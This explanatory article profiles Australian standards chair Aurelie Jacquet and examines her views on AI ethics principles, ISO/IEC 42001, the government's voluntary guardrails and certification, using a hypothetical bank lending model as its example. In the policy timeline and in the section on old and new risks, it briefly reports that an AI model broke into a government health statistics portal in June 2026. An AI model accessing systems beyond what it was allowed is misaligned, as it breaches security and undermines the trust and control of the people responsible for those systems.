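# Aurelie Jacquet on Australia's responsible AI policy and mandatory guardrails

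## Who is Aurelie Jacquet, and what part has she played in Australian AI policy?

Aurelie Jacquet is a lawyer and consultant who has chaired Australia's national committee on artificial intelligence standards since December 2018. In 2024 she also sat on a temporary group of twelve experts who advised the federal government on high-risk uses of AI. Her field is usually called "responsible AI", which means the policies, tests and controls an organisation uses to keep an AI system lawful and safe.

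The Australian Government has mostly relied on voluntary measures in that field. In November 2019 it published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. In Australian policy, a guardrail is a required or recommended practice, such as testing or record keeping. The government set that proposal aside in December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced different binding duties for the companies that build the most advanced models. Jacquet works on technical standards, which are documents that turn a broad aim into requirements someone can check. Standards stay voluntary until a person or body with some leverage demands them.

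### From algorithmic trading to AI

Jacquet earned law degrees in France and Australia and practised for more than 18 years in financial services, according to Standards Australia's *Aurelie Jacquet*, a profile that appears to date from 2022. In early 2026, she described her legal career on *Scaling AI Responsibly*, an episode of Miah Hammond-Errey's podcast Technology & Security. She had been a litigator, with cases ranging from aviation rules to the construction of a tower, and had also worked in international arbitration and in the privacy team of a large organisation.

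Jacquet came to AI through a compliance job overseeing algorithmic traders, who use programs that place orders in a market by preset rules. A compliance officer has to make sure the programs and their owners stay within the law. Standards Australia, paraphrasing her view, says she lived through the global financial crisis and the regulatory backlash against algorithmic traders that followed, and concluded that an industry should agree on good practice early and internationally. Early agreement would promote responsible use of algorithms, separate good actors from bad ones, and perhaps prevent a harsh response from regulators. Her reasoning is presumably that without an accepted account of good conduct, regulators will struggle to tell careful firms from careless ones when things go wrong, and may write rules that restrict both.

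On the Technology and Security podcast, Jacquet said that if a firm can do only one thing with an AI system, it should "monitor, monitor, monitor". A firm that leaves a trading algorithm unwatched has to work backwards to find out what happened, and automation repeats any fault at scale. Trading firms kept what they called a "red button". Jacquet prefers "fail safe", meaning a way to take an algorithm out of action and replace it with something safer.

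She also treats trading as a preview of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In the markets, one firm's buying algorithm could set off others that pushed up the price, and she expects shopping agents to do the same to the price of tennis shoes. But trades leave a digital trail, so a regulator can see who pushed a price and ask the firm to justify it. Nobody has an equivalent view of agents buying and selling elsewhere, and she says this is why many countries are pushing for registers and audits of AI systems. She does not expect companies to hand over their designs. She recalled that an exchange once tried to get traders to reveal their underlying models and never succeeded.

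The trading story is good evidence for monitoring and keeping records. It is weaker evidence that early agreement would have softened the backlash, which is a counterfactual, and neither the profile nor the interview offers a case where it did. The markets she describes also had binding rules, and regulators who would question a firm about a trade it could not justify, so her history supports records backed by law at least as well as it supports voluntary agreement in advance. She also says the hardest part of the trading episode was explaining to regulators quickly enough what the algorithms were doing, and AI presents the same task to every regulator at once.

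### How an international AI standard is made

Jacquet now pursues early agreement through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the standards on AI. The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Within each country, most of the work falls to a national "mirror committee", which follows the international drafts and decides the country's position on them. Jacquet chairs Australia's mirror committee, IT-043, which is part of Standards Australia.

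A standard starts as a proposal to the member countries. If enough of them back it, a working group of experts from those countries drafts it, with a convenor running the group and an editor managing the text. The draft then moves through stages, which are shown by the letters in front of its number. The speakers in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, a June event held before ISO published its main AI management standard in December 2023, included the editor of an "AWI" (approved work item) on beneficial AI systems and the editor of a "CD" (committee draft) on the data life cycle. National committees comment on each draft, the working group revises it, and the countries vote. Each country has one vote, so Australia's counts as much as that of the United States or China. ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial points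 and which does not require unanimity.

SC 42's output has grown quickly. When Cassagnes, the president of Luxembourg's mirror committee, interviewed one of its experts some years ago, the subcommittee had published 6 standards and had 21 in development. By October 2025, when more than 180 experts were about to meet in Sydney for a plenary, it had published 39 and had 45 in development (Standards Australia, 2025). The number of countries involved has also grown. Jacquet spoke of 29 in the earlier profile, and for the Sydney meeting she said that Australia's experts had worked with 49 other countries since 2017.

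According to Standards Australia, she prefers this forum because of its equal vote and ISO's record of reaching consensus on complicated subjects. Her time in arbitration also seems to influence her preference. "I've never seen the world adopting one regulation ever," she told Technology and Security, and if national laws continue to differ, a shared technical document beneath them becomes more useful. She wants Australia to help write that document rather than adopt what others write.

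Countries have equal votes, but some participants have more influence over the drafting. Among the people ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists, the editor of the management standard worked for Microsoft in Ireland, another Microsoft employee was one of the chairs of Germany's AI committee, and an Intel director chaired the American one. Public bodies also take part, and an official of Germany's accreditation authority led the project on rules for those who audit and certify AI management systems. But standards work depends heavily on experts whose employers pay for their time, and a large technology company can spare more of them than a consumer group can. Australia's vote therefore gives it a check on the final text, but less protection against a draft that a few well-staffed firms have shaped from the start.

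As chair of IT-043, Jacquet leads the Australian side of this work and guides the committee towards a national position on each draft. She describes herself as Australia's head of delegation at ISO. The chair influences what the committee discusses and how it settles disagreements, but has little power to decide alone. The vote belongs to Standards Australia, which is not a government department, so Jacquet is not stating government policy when she speaks as chair.

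### Why a standard binds nobody by itself

ISO's magazine describes AI standards as "voluntary consensus standards", so companies can ignore them. The pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere. Jacquet's usual example is ISO 27001, the information security standard. Large buyers ask suppliers whether they comply with it, and a supplier that wants the contract needs to be able to say yes. She hopes that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, will become part of procurement in the same way.

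A legislature can also press firms to follow a standard, by writing it into law or by treating compliance with it as a way to satisfy a legal duty. European standards bodies are drafting AI standards to support the European Union's AI Act on roughly that model. A regulator can ask the firms it supervises to show that they meet a standard. Jacquet sees insurers as another possible source of pressure. She told Technology and Security that most have not yet offered specific cover for AI, but that some are studying which frameworks reduce the risk and might one day reward firms that follow them.

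These routes protect different people. A procurement clause protects the buyer who insisted on it. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, that person is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. This is one reason the choice between voluntary and mandatory rules matters even in a country with good standards.

### Advisory posts and a consulting business

Jacquet has advised several governments and international bodies, often at the same time. Her best-documented post is on the federal AI Expert Group. ProcessOnline's *Government announces AI expert group* names her among its 12 appointees and notes that she chaired the standards committee, though she did not chair the group itself. The group first met on 2 February 2024 to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on matters including guardrails for high-risk AI. The trade publication FST gave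 30 June as the end of the group's term. Membership put her in touch with the officials preparing the policy, but it is not evidence of which options she favoured.

Jacquet belongs to a committee on the New South Wales government's use of AI, but sources give it different names. 6GWorld calls it the "AI Advisory Committee", the Australian Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members* calls it the "AI Assurance Committee", and Jacquet called it the "AI Assessment Committee" in 2026. These may be successive names for one body. None of the three sources gives the year she joined.

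Jacquet has worked as an expert on AI risk and accountability and on AI incidents for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. She held an OECD role by February 2024 and still held one in 2026. In 2021 the European Commission appointed her to an outreach project. She recalls that experts on the project brought the Commission reports on how other parts of the world were shaping AI policy. She has also been a principal research consultant on responsible AI at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Standards Australia's profile of her listed that post but gave no starting date.

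Jacquet and a co-chair also led the development of an accredited certification programme for AI in lending, under an alliance of the World Economic Forum, and won a Responsible AI Institute award for it in 2021. In December 2023 she represented Standards Australia at a summit in Delhi. According to Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence in the APEC Region* (2023), she argued there that shared standards could help countries harmonise their approaches to AI regulation.

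Jacquet told Technology and Security that the federal and New South Wales expert committees both worked because they brought government, academia and industry together. She said this let experts debate their differences with each other instead of sending officials conflicting advice. She did not list consumer groups or unions among the participants.

Jacquet is also chief executive of Ethical AI Consulting, which helps firms implement responsible AI. Hammond-Errey introduced her as an adviser to Fortune 500 companies and to members of the ASX 20, the twenty largest companies on the Australian stock exchange. Jacquet said she had recently worked with Amazon Web Services on a guide for teams that build AI systems, and had helped with a public report by the Commonwealth Bank on its use of AI. Amazon Web Services was also a sponsor of the Sydney plenary. Consulting gives her first-hand knowledge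 of what companies can manage in practice, and a commercial interest in the spread of standards, since firms that adopt one often pay for help.

### Timeline of federal policy

Federal policy changed direction twice while Jacquet chaired IT-043. Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, traces how the government backed away from its 2024 proposals after industry warned they would harm productivity and innovation. The government returned to binding rules after an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal in June 2026, an incident described in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The planned rules would cover developers of the most advanced models, whereas the 2024 guardrails would also have applied to organisations that only used AI in high-risk settings.

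- November 2019: The government publishes the AI Ethics Principles.
- 2023: The government consults the public on safe and responsible AI.
- January 2024: The government issues its interim response to the consultation.
- September 2024: The government releases the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which contains ten voluntary guardrails, and the proposals paper on mandatory ones.
- October 2025: The Guidance for AI Adoption, with six voluntary practices, replaces the Voluntary AI Safety Standard.
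- December 2025: The National AI Plan relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance; the mandatory guardrails will not proceed "at this time".
- July 2026: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese outlines mandatory power and water rules for large data centres, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) reports, and the government sets up an Office of AI.
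- September 2026: The government consults on data centres and AI training in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), and orders a rapid review of AI cyber breaches.
- November 2026: The government accepts all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), and announces a regulator for frontier AI companies, with no date yet for the legislation, as EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes.

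## What does she think ethics principles leave undone?

The eight AI Ethics Principles of 2019 are voluntary, but five companies, including Telstra, National Australia Bank and the Commonwealth Bank, signed up to test them in practice, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*. The list below condenses the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019).

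- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should benefit people, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: AI should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
- Fairness: AI should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: AI should respect privacy and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: AI should work reliably for its intended purpose.
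- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to tell when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answer for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The department's longer notes go beyond aims in places, such as by calling for monitoring and testing under reliability and compliance with anti-discrimination law under fairness. But they leave the hard decisions to the reader. For example, people can challenge a system only if its impact is "significant", which depends on the context.

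The department now writes about the principles in the past tense. On its page, updated on 2 December 2025, it says that they "guided" businesses and governments, and that the Guidance for AI Adoption "evolves" them. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, still has the older wording, that the principles "will help" achieve fairer outcomes. The APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for public servants, still describes them in the present tense.

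### From an aim to a use case

On Technology and Security, Jacquet described how the field's vocabulary has changed. "Ethical AI" was an aspiration, expressed in goals and principles. Once incidents appeared, people began to speak of "responsible AI", which put the onus on organisations because nobody wanted to regulate the technology. "Safe AI" followed as people built these systems into daily life. She thinks the three overlap in practice, and gives bias as an example. No dataset is complete, so a team has to decide which trade-offs it can make without hurting anyone. It should also improve the data beyond what the law requires where it can.

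In April 2026, Jacquet argued that organisations should not stop at principles. *The moment “responsible AI” becomes real* (Hamer, 2026) quotes her as saying that high-level policy can be "very nice", but if an organisation cannot tailor its policies to the use case, "they're not worth the piece of paper they've been written on." A use case is one particular job for one system, such as screening loan applications.

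Hamer, rather than Jacquet, lists the questions that a tailored policy has to answer. A team needs to know what fairness means with this data in this context, what evidence it must show before launch, who may approve the launch and who may stop the system. Jacquet recalled that in 2018 teams asked her something close to the first question, "How do you do fairness?" By Hamer's paraphrase, the teams started from the beginning and worked out what fairness meant for their own products, rather than getting a checklist from her.

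On the podcast she put the choice of use case first, saying a team should check what the law requires of the product, whether it has suitable data, and whether anyone needs the service. She estimated, without giving a count, that about three quarters of the incidents she sees come from teams that had not understood the requirements on their own product or service. If that is roughly right, many AI failures come from ignorance of ordinary law, and better-written ethics principles would not have prevented them.

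Her line about worthless paper is too strong, as one of her own examples shows. She told Hamer that some organisations had banned emotion recognition because they judged it too inaccurate. She offered this as a sign of a clear "risk appetite", meaning a stated view of which risks an organisation will accept. A blanket ban is a high-level policy that works without tailoring. Her criticism fits policies that only tell staff to be fair.

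### An illustration: fairness in lending

Suppose a bank wants a model to recommend which personal loan applications to approve. The bank accepts that the model should not discriminate unfairly, but "unfairly" has at least two sensible readings. The bank could aim to approve the same share of all applicants from each group, or the same share of the applicants from each group who would repay. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) warn in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, an interview study of AI practitioners, that an algorithm cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

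For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two groups, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. In both groups, a model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so good borrowers have the same chance in either group. Yet the model approves 740 people in the first group (720 plus 20) and only 580 in the second (540 plus 40). To make the totals equal, the bank would have to turn away more good borrowers from the first group or lend to more people in the second who would default. Someone with authority over lending should make that choice, with legal advice, because otherwise a data scientist will make it by default.

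If the bank picks the second reading, its control could be a test before launch to check that approval rates for good borrowers differ by no more than three percentage points between groups. The evidence would be the test results, a record of the data's sources and gaps, and the signature of the executive who accepted the results.

The bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so its test reveals little about the people it refused. It may also have no data on ethnicity. The bank should record both gaps in the file.

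After launch, staff would track approvals, defaults and complaints each month. If the difference between groups passed the limit, a named manager would withdraw the model and send applications back to an older scorecard or to human assessors. Throughout, refused applicants could ask for a review. Another bank could start from the same principle, choose the other reading and defend it.

### Accountability and oversight

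The eighth principle covers accountability and human oversight in a single sentence, and Jacquet thinks people often confuse the two. Oversight means watching a system and stepping in, while accountability means answering for what it does. She told Hamer that oversight "helps for accountability", but an organisation will still be accountable if things go wrong. According to Hamer, she would usually leave accountability with the part of the business that uses the system to deliver a service, because it understands the setting.

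An organisation that confuses them tends to respond to AI by adding committees. Jacquet described a "committee lock", in which a proposal circulates among the privacy, security and risk committees and nobody has the power to decide. Her test for a launch is whether an executive can honestly claim to understand the risk, and can explain why AI is better than the alternative and how the system will keep performing.

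She also doubts that human oversight works as well as people hope. On the podcast she said that it can't be constant, and that software now "nudges" people, steering their choices without their noticing. Drawing on her time as a litigator, she asked who would take on a case if everyone's AI tool gave it a 1% chance of winning. Reviewers need time to think and a properly designed way to intervene. In the lending example, an assessor with two minutes per file would probably approve whatever the model recommends, and the bank's paperwork would still record a human check.

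### Old risks, new sources

Jacquet told Hamer that AI is "amplifying risk and creating new risk source" rather than creating new risk. In her view, privacy, security and fairness were problems before AI, but AI changes where harm starts and how fast and widely it spreads. For example, security staff used to protect data and now have to protect the model as well. She concludes that organisations should extend the privacy, security and risk work they already do. As Hamer interprets her point, a separate regime for AI would leave teams translating between two systems and tempted to bypass one.

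The claim is hard to test, because almost any harm fits under some old heading. For example, an AI model broke into a government health statistics portal in June 2026, and that was also a security breach. Her claim is more useful as advice about which teams should do the work. She allows one exception. On the podcast, she said she may have been wrong to think AI would not change society much, because it gives everyone the power to choose persuasive words, and the people being nudged cannot see how the nudging works.

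She argues for monitoring because AI systems change after launch. The performance of earlier models dropped over time, so a team had to know when and why in order to retrain them. Developers now update generative models regularly, so a business that uses one has to check after each update that it still does the job. She said many firms are not in the habit of checking because they are used to releasing a product and waiting for customers to complain.

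Monitoring also makes her fail-safe possible, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can replace the algorithm. The safer substitute has to exist already, so a bank that has dismissed its loan assessors may have nothing to fall back on. One engineer in the interview study said that developers think about failing safely as they build, but that "there's only so much you can think ahead".

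### Do organisations stop at principles?

The best-known Australian figures come from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), produced by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant and sponsored by the government's National AI Centre. In March and April 2024, the firm ran a 15-minute online survey of 413 people who help set AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Agreement with eight statements of good performance, one for each principle, averaged 78%, while use of eight matching practices averaged 29%.

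Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) reported these numbers as shares of businesses, but they are averages across statements and practices, so the size of the gap depends on which practice the researchers paired with each statement. Some pairs are revealing, such as the one on contestability, where 73% agreed that they had a timely process for challenging AI, while 30% had set up a way for members of the public harmed by a system to obtain redress. Other pairs match loosely. For transparency, the researchers chose public reporting of a system's limitations, which 29% did. If they had chosen documentation of the development process, the figure would have been 49%.

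A year later, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people. The share who said they had robust processes to minimise unfair treatment had risen from 69% to 76%, but the share who had selected measures of fairness had barely changed, from 35% to 34%. The bank in the illustration needed fairness measures first, so this comparison supports Jacquet better than the headline gap does.

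Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports a different gap: 58% were highly confident in their human control of AI, but only 23% had specific oversight measures. Those measures had to reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature, which is a demanding test. The full report also shows that 37% had mechanisms for a human to intervene in AI decisions. This is closer to the subject of the confidence question, and using this figure cuts the gap from 35 points to 21.

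Nearly 250 organisations later chose to assess themselves with an online version of the Index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 45% of them had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 20% had robust processes to detect problems such as declining performance once a system was live. Jacquet complains of this pattern of committees with little monitoring. All these surveys rely on what organisations report about themselves, and Fifth Quadrant sells help closing the gaps it measures.

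The interviews by Sanderson and colleagues give a better idea of why the gap exists. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO between February and April 2021, and the median interview lasted 37 minutes. Each participant read a summary of the AI Ethics Principles and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, fairness in 10 and human-centred values in 3.

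Participants took fairness to mean different things. For some it meant training a model on diverse data, and for others removing identifying details. One wanted the people who bear a system's costs to share its benefits. Another said that medical research sometimes has to exclude groups to find a signal, but a loan system must treat every population the same. Participants also described trade-offs that the principles do not settle, such as choosing a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain.

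They also disagreed about accountability. One held the creator of a technology as responsible as the people who decide how to use it, while another said developers can't control what happens to a system in ten years. This disagreement complicates Jacquet's view that the business using the system is accountable. In the 2025 Index, 67% of organisations used AI from outside vendors and only 21% had checked a vendor's claims about performance, so a business can be accountable for a system it knows too little about to control.

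Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the principles suit the people AI affects better than the people who build it, and they proposed adding design notes for developers. Their sample came from one research agency before the boom in generative AI, so it cannot show how common these problems are in business. Two of the study's authors, Qinghua Lu and Jon Whittle, also wrote a catalogue of responsible AI practices with an "A. Jacquet", presumably Aurelie Jacquet, so the study is not wholly separate from her circle.

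### What the principles are still good for

One reply to Jacquet is that principles were only meant to give organisations a common set of headings, and others can fill in the detail. Australian governments added such detail in 2024 with a national framework for AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as it should and being able to show it. The version the Department of Finance publishes sets out practices under each of the eight principles. Under fairness, agencies should define the term for each use case and check data for bias. Under reliability, they should run pilots, monitor live systems and be ready to switch one off quickly. The framework also draws on the catalogue Jacquet appears to have co-written.

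She would probably accept much of this reply. On the podcast she called an AI policy "the first step", and objected to organisations that expand their use of AI without controls behind the policy. The framework leaves some of her problem unsolved, since a team told to define fairness in context must still find the definition. But a shared list helps agencies compare their work, and it reminds a team to consider contestability when its engineers care mostly about accuracy.

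In the 2024 Index, 67% of respondents had heard of the AI Ethics Principles, ranging from 45% in the least advanced group to 94% in the most advanced. The principles may have prompted the more advanced organisations to act, or organisations that were already active may have been more likely to come across them.

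## Why does she want Australian guidance built on ISO/IEC 42001?

Jacquet wants organisations to back their principles with controls, and she points them to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to control an activity. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow the standard. It sets requirements for the organisation and does not set a threshold that a particular model must meet.

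### How the standard works

Suppose the bank in the lending example wants to follow ISO/IEC 42001. It first decides which parts of the business and which AI systems its management system will cover. It considers its legal duties and the needs of customers, staff and regulators. Senior managers adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and provide the money and training.

The bank then makes two kinds of assessment. According to the glossary in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), a risk assessment emphasises financial, reputational and legal consequences for the organisation, while an impact assessment focuses on the people affected and society. For the loan model, the risk assessment would cover bad debts and fines, and the impact assessment would cover the effect on a family that the bank wrongly turns away.

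Next the bank chooses its controls, which an annex to the standard groups by subject. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches them to a testing framework from Singapore, includes controls on reporting concerns and documenting data resources. The bank can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it, and internal auditors check whether staff do what the policies require. Managers review the results, fix faults and their causes, and repeat the cycle.

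Certification is optional. If a firm seeks it, an outside company audits the management system in two stages, normally reviewing documents and readiness before checking what happens in practice. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), a guide from a company that sells these audits, lists a firm's size, structure and objectives among the influences on its management system. Two certified firms may therefore have quite different systems.

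### The ten guardrails and their ISO references

Standards Australia (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 on 16 February 2024 and expected it to be "the key standard for AI governance in Australia and internationally".

The government drew on it that September in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). Its first nine guardrails closely match the mandatory ones that the government proposed the same month. The ten tell organisations to:

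1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for AI, a strategy and staff training.
2. Identify and reduce risks through a risk management process.
3. Protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test models and systems before launch and monitor them afterwards.
5. Make sure people can control a system or intervene in it.
6. Tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
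7. Give people affected by AI a way to challenge its use or outcomes.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Consult the people affected, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The department named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, as the most important international standards behind the guardrails. It also used endnotes to link individual guardrail items to ISO clauses, and 66 of the 83 endnotes to the guardrails cite ISO/IEC 42001.

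Guardrail 2 is the closest match to ISO/IEC 42001. It recommends that an organisation assess the risks of each system, and the endnote cites clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2, on planning and carrying out risk assessments. The item on impact assessment cites 6.1.4 and 8.4, and the item on putting controls in place cites 6.1.3 and 8.3. A bank that met those clauses would already have done most of what guardrail 2 recommends.

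Guardrail 5, on human control, matches the standard less closely. Most of its ISO references are to clause 7, on resources and competence, so they support having a skilled overseer. But the item that gives the overseer authority to intervene has no ISO reference, and Jacquet's fail-safe depends on that authority. The item on overseeing other companies' AI cites clause 10.2, which the department uses elsewhere for finding and correcting faults.

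The main ISO reference for guardrail 7 is control A.8.3, which covers letting outsiders report harm. Reporting a harm does not necessarily get a decision reconsidered. The guardrail's items on putting someone in charge of challenges and creating a process to review them have no ISO reference.

Guardrail 8 has none. This overstates the gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers, and the department cites one under guardrail 6. Still, the standard seems to match the guardrails better on an organisation's internal management than on its obligations to outsiders.

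The department also added Australian material. It told organisations to apply the Australian Privacy Principles and to respect Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the right of First Nations peoples to govern data about them. It cited no ISO clause for either of these or for guardrail 10's goals on diversity and fairness.

Jacquet had at least one way to contribute to this work, through the National AI Centre's "AI at Scale" think tank, which the department thanks for its input. IT Brief's *Australia adopts pioneering standard for AI management* described her as the think tank's head in February 2024. The department does not record what she or the think tank recommended.

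### What the 2025 guidance kept

The National AI Centre, part of the department, published the replacement on 21 October 2025, the week of the Sydney plenary. The Guidance for AI Adoption condenses the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control.

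The centre had heard that most businesses, especially small ones, wanted simpler advice. *Governance doesn't stand still*, by Bloch, Guyot and Griffith, explains that the centre therefore wrote a short "Foundations" version for beginners and low-risk uses, and a longer version for organisations with more experience or riskier systems. The earlier document focused on "deployers", the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service. The new one also covers developers, and its advice to those who build general-purpose AI includes testing for dangers such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

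The National AI Centre still names ISO/IEC 42001 as a key example of the standards behind the guidance. Under the longer version, organisations are still expected to run an "AI management system", a term it defines with reference to ISO.

The current guidance, however, no longer includes the clause references. For alignment with international standards, the centre directs readers to a "crosswalk", but the table at the back of the guidance only matches the old guardrails to the new practices. A bank that wants the ISO clause behind a new practice has to find the old guardrail item, then look up its endnote in a document the government has replaced. Some entries in the table also cite practices that aren't in the guidance. The table lists practice 2.4.2 for the old item on reviewing challenges and 4.5.2 for the old item on developers' disclosures, but the text appears to be in 2.3.2 and 4.3.2.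 Jacquet presumably values the guidance as a link to the international standard, so she has reason to want the endnotes back.

### One set of controls for countries with different laws

In her interview with Technology and Security, Jacquet argued for the standard in general and did not discuss either version of the government's guidance. Her reasons apply to Australia as well as other countries.

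Her main reason is that a shared standard can link countries whose laws differ, and she gave Singapore as an example. After Australia adopted the standard, Singapore became interested, and in February 2025 the two countries held a session where Singapore launched its own adoption. Their regulation differs, but she thinks they now "agree on the key control that needs to be in place".

Sources in Singapore support this account in outline. *Singapore Standard ISO / IEC 42001*, from RIMAS, the country's risk and insurance management association, dates the launch to 19 February 2025. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* confirms that the government agency led the national adoption and a programme to accredit the bodies that certify firms.

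An Australian lender that expanded to Singapore could reuse its policies, assessments and audit records, but would still have to obey Singapore's lending and privacy laws. The lender would save more if regulators or customers there accepted an Australian auditor's certificate in place of their own checks, but Jacquet's example does not include this. The standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two firms with the same controls could tolerate very different error rates.

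The standard's limits are clearer in Europe. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard is mainly about an organisation's practices, while the European Union's AI Act targets the development and deployment of individual systems. A certificate therefore does not establish that a firm complies with the Act. The consortium is sympathetic to the standard, since one of its representatives leads a working group linked to SC 42. Standards Australia was too optimistic when it announced that companies could "ensure regulatory compliance" by adhering to the standard, and a more defensible claim is that the paperwork gives them a head start.

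### Buyers and insurers

Jacquet's second reason is that buyers can press suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, as they do with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The two standards share a clause structure, so a supplier with a working security system already has management reviews and a process for handling risk, and can extend them to AI.

Suppliers with no earlier ISO certification have more to do. The AIQI Consortium warns that they may lack regular reviews, engaged leaders and formal risk management. If large buyers insist on a certificate, they may favour large suppliers, which would be awkward because the Australian government has just simplified its guidance for small firms.

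The Department of Industry, Science and Resources instead gives procurement advice with nine of its ten guardrails, telling buyers to put specific duties in the contract, such as who monitors the system and how to raise a contested outcome. None of the advice tells them to demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A bank buying a loan model would probably learn more from negotiating those terms than from a certificate, because the terms concern the product it is buying. Few Australian organisations check their vendors' performance claims, and a certificate could give them another reason not to.

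If insurers reward good practice, as she hopes, they would provide a useful test of the standard, because an insurer that gives certified firms a discount loses money if those firms make as many claims as everyone else. Neither her podcast interview nor her conversation with Hamer includes figures on whether certified organisations have fewer AI incidents, and insurers would have a reason to collect them. But their data would cover only losses that firms have to pay for, so it would miss an applicant who never learns that a model wrongly refused her.

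### Certificates and "justified trust"

On Technology and Security, Jacquet said that nobody can guarantee trust, because people trust in different ways. Organisations can instead offer "justified trust", a term she credits to work in the United Kingdom. An independent body certifies that the right controls are in place, and "people can make their mind up whether they want to use it". She said this is why she works in certification, where she also has a professional interest.

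The argument is strongest for customers who have a choice, such as a business that can pick another supplier. A loan applicant usually cannot choose which model a lender uses to assess her.

Jacquet spoke of certifying an AI system, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. She may have been thinking of schemes like the lending programme she helped to lead. According to the AIQI Consortium, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, and a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational. A bank could certify its fraud team and leave the loan model outside the scope, so anyone relying on a certificate should ask to see the scope.

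Even with the loan model in scope, the auditor would mostly check the bank's process. The auditor could confirm that the bank set its three-point limit on differences in approval rates, recorded its reasons and ran the test, but the standard contains no limit to compare with the bank's.

Standards for monitoring have a similar gap. The consortium says no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent through retraining or a change of technology. Auditors therefore have little agreed guidance on part of monitoring, the control Jacquet puts first.

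She does not present the standard as sufficient. She told Hamer that standards set "the must do", which Hamer explains as baseline controls that leave organisations to work out the detailed steps. Her slides, *Implementing GenAI responsibly* (Jacquet, 2024), also place ISO/IEC 42001 among more technical documents on data quality, unwanted bias and the robustness of neural networks, some of them unfinished at the time. She probably wants organisations to use several standards together. That is reasonable, but a buyer cannot tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether the firm used the others.

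### Shaping the rules

Jacquet's remaining reason is Australia's influence over international rules. She told Technology and Security that Australia "cannot be a taker" of those rules and has to help shape them, because its companies depend on global supply chains and its regulation is linked to other countries' rules. On its own, this is a reason to join the committee, which Australia could do while writing its guidance from scratch. It also supports using the standard if Australia's experts have influenced the text, since local firms then get rules that suit them. She says they have, but in the interview she did not name a clause that Australia changed.

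Critics of standard-setting often say that industry has too much influence over it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* describes an event held in Singapore in April 2026 alongside an SC 42 plenary, where Jacquet joined a panel on standards for the region. A director at Huawei, who also leads one of SC 42's working groups, gave a keynote. The panel on gaps in AI standards included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, along with officials from Singapore and the United States. None of the listed speakers came from a consumer group or a union. The event was a public discussion and not a drafting session, but it gives some idea of who takes part in standard-setting.

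The closest she comes to a reply is that each country has an equal vote at ISO. That protects small countries from large ones, but it does less to limit the influence of a multinational with staff on several national committees, such as Microsoft. According to Standards Australia, Microsoft also sponsored the Sydney plenary.

Building national guidance on the standard gives other groups a chance to contribute. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared the ten guardrails, it consulted the consumer group Choice and sent drafts to the Human Rights Commissioner and the National Indigenous Australians Agency, as well as to Standards Australia. An ISO baseline with Australian additions is compatible with everything Jacquet has said in public, and it addresses the criticism better than the equal vote does.

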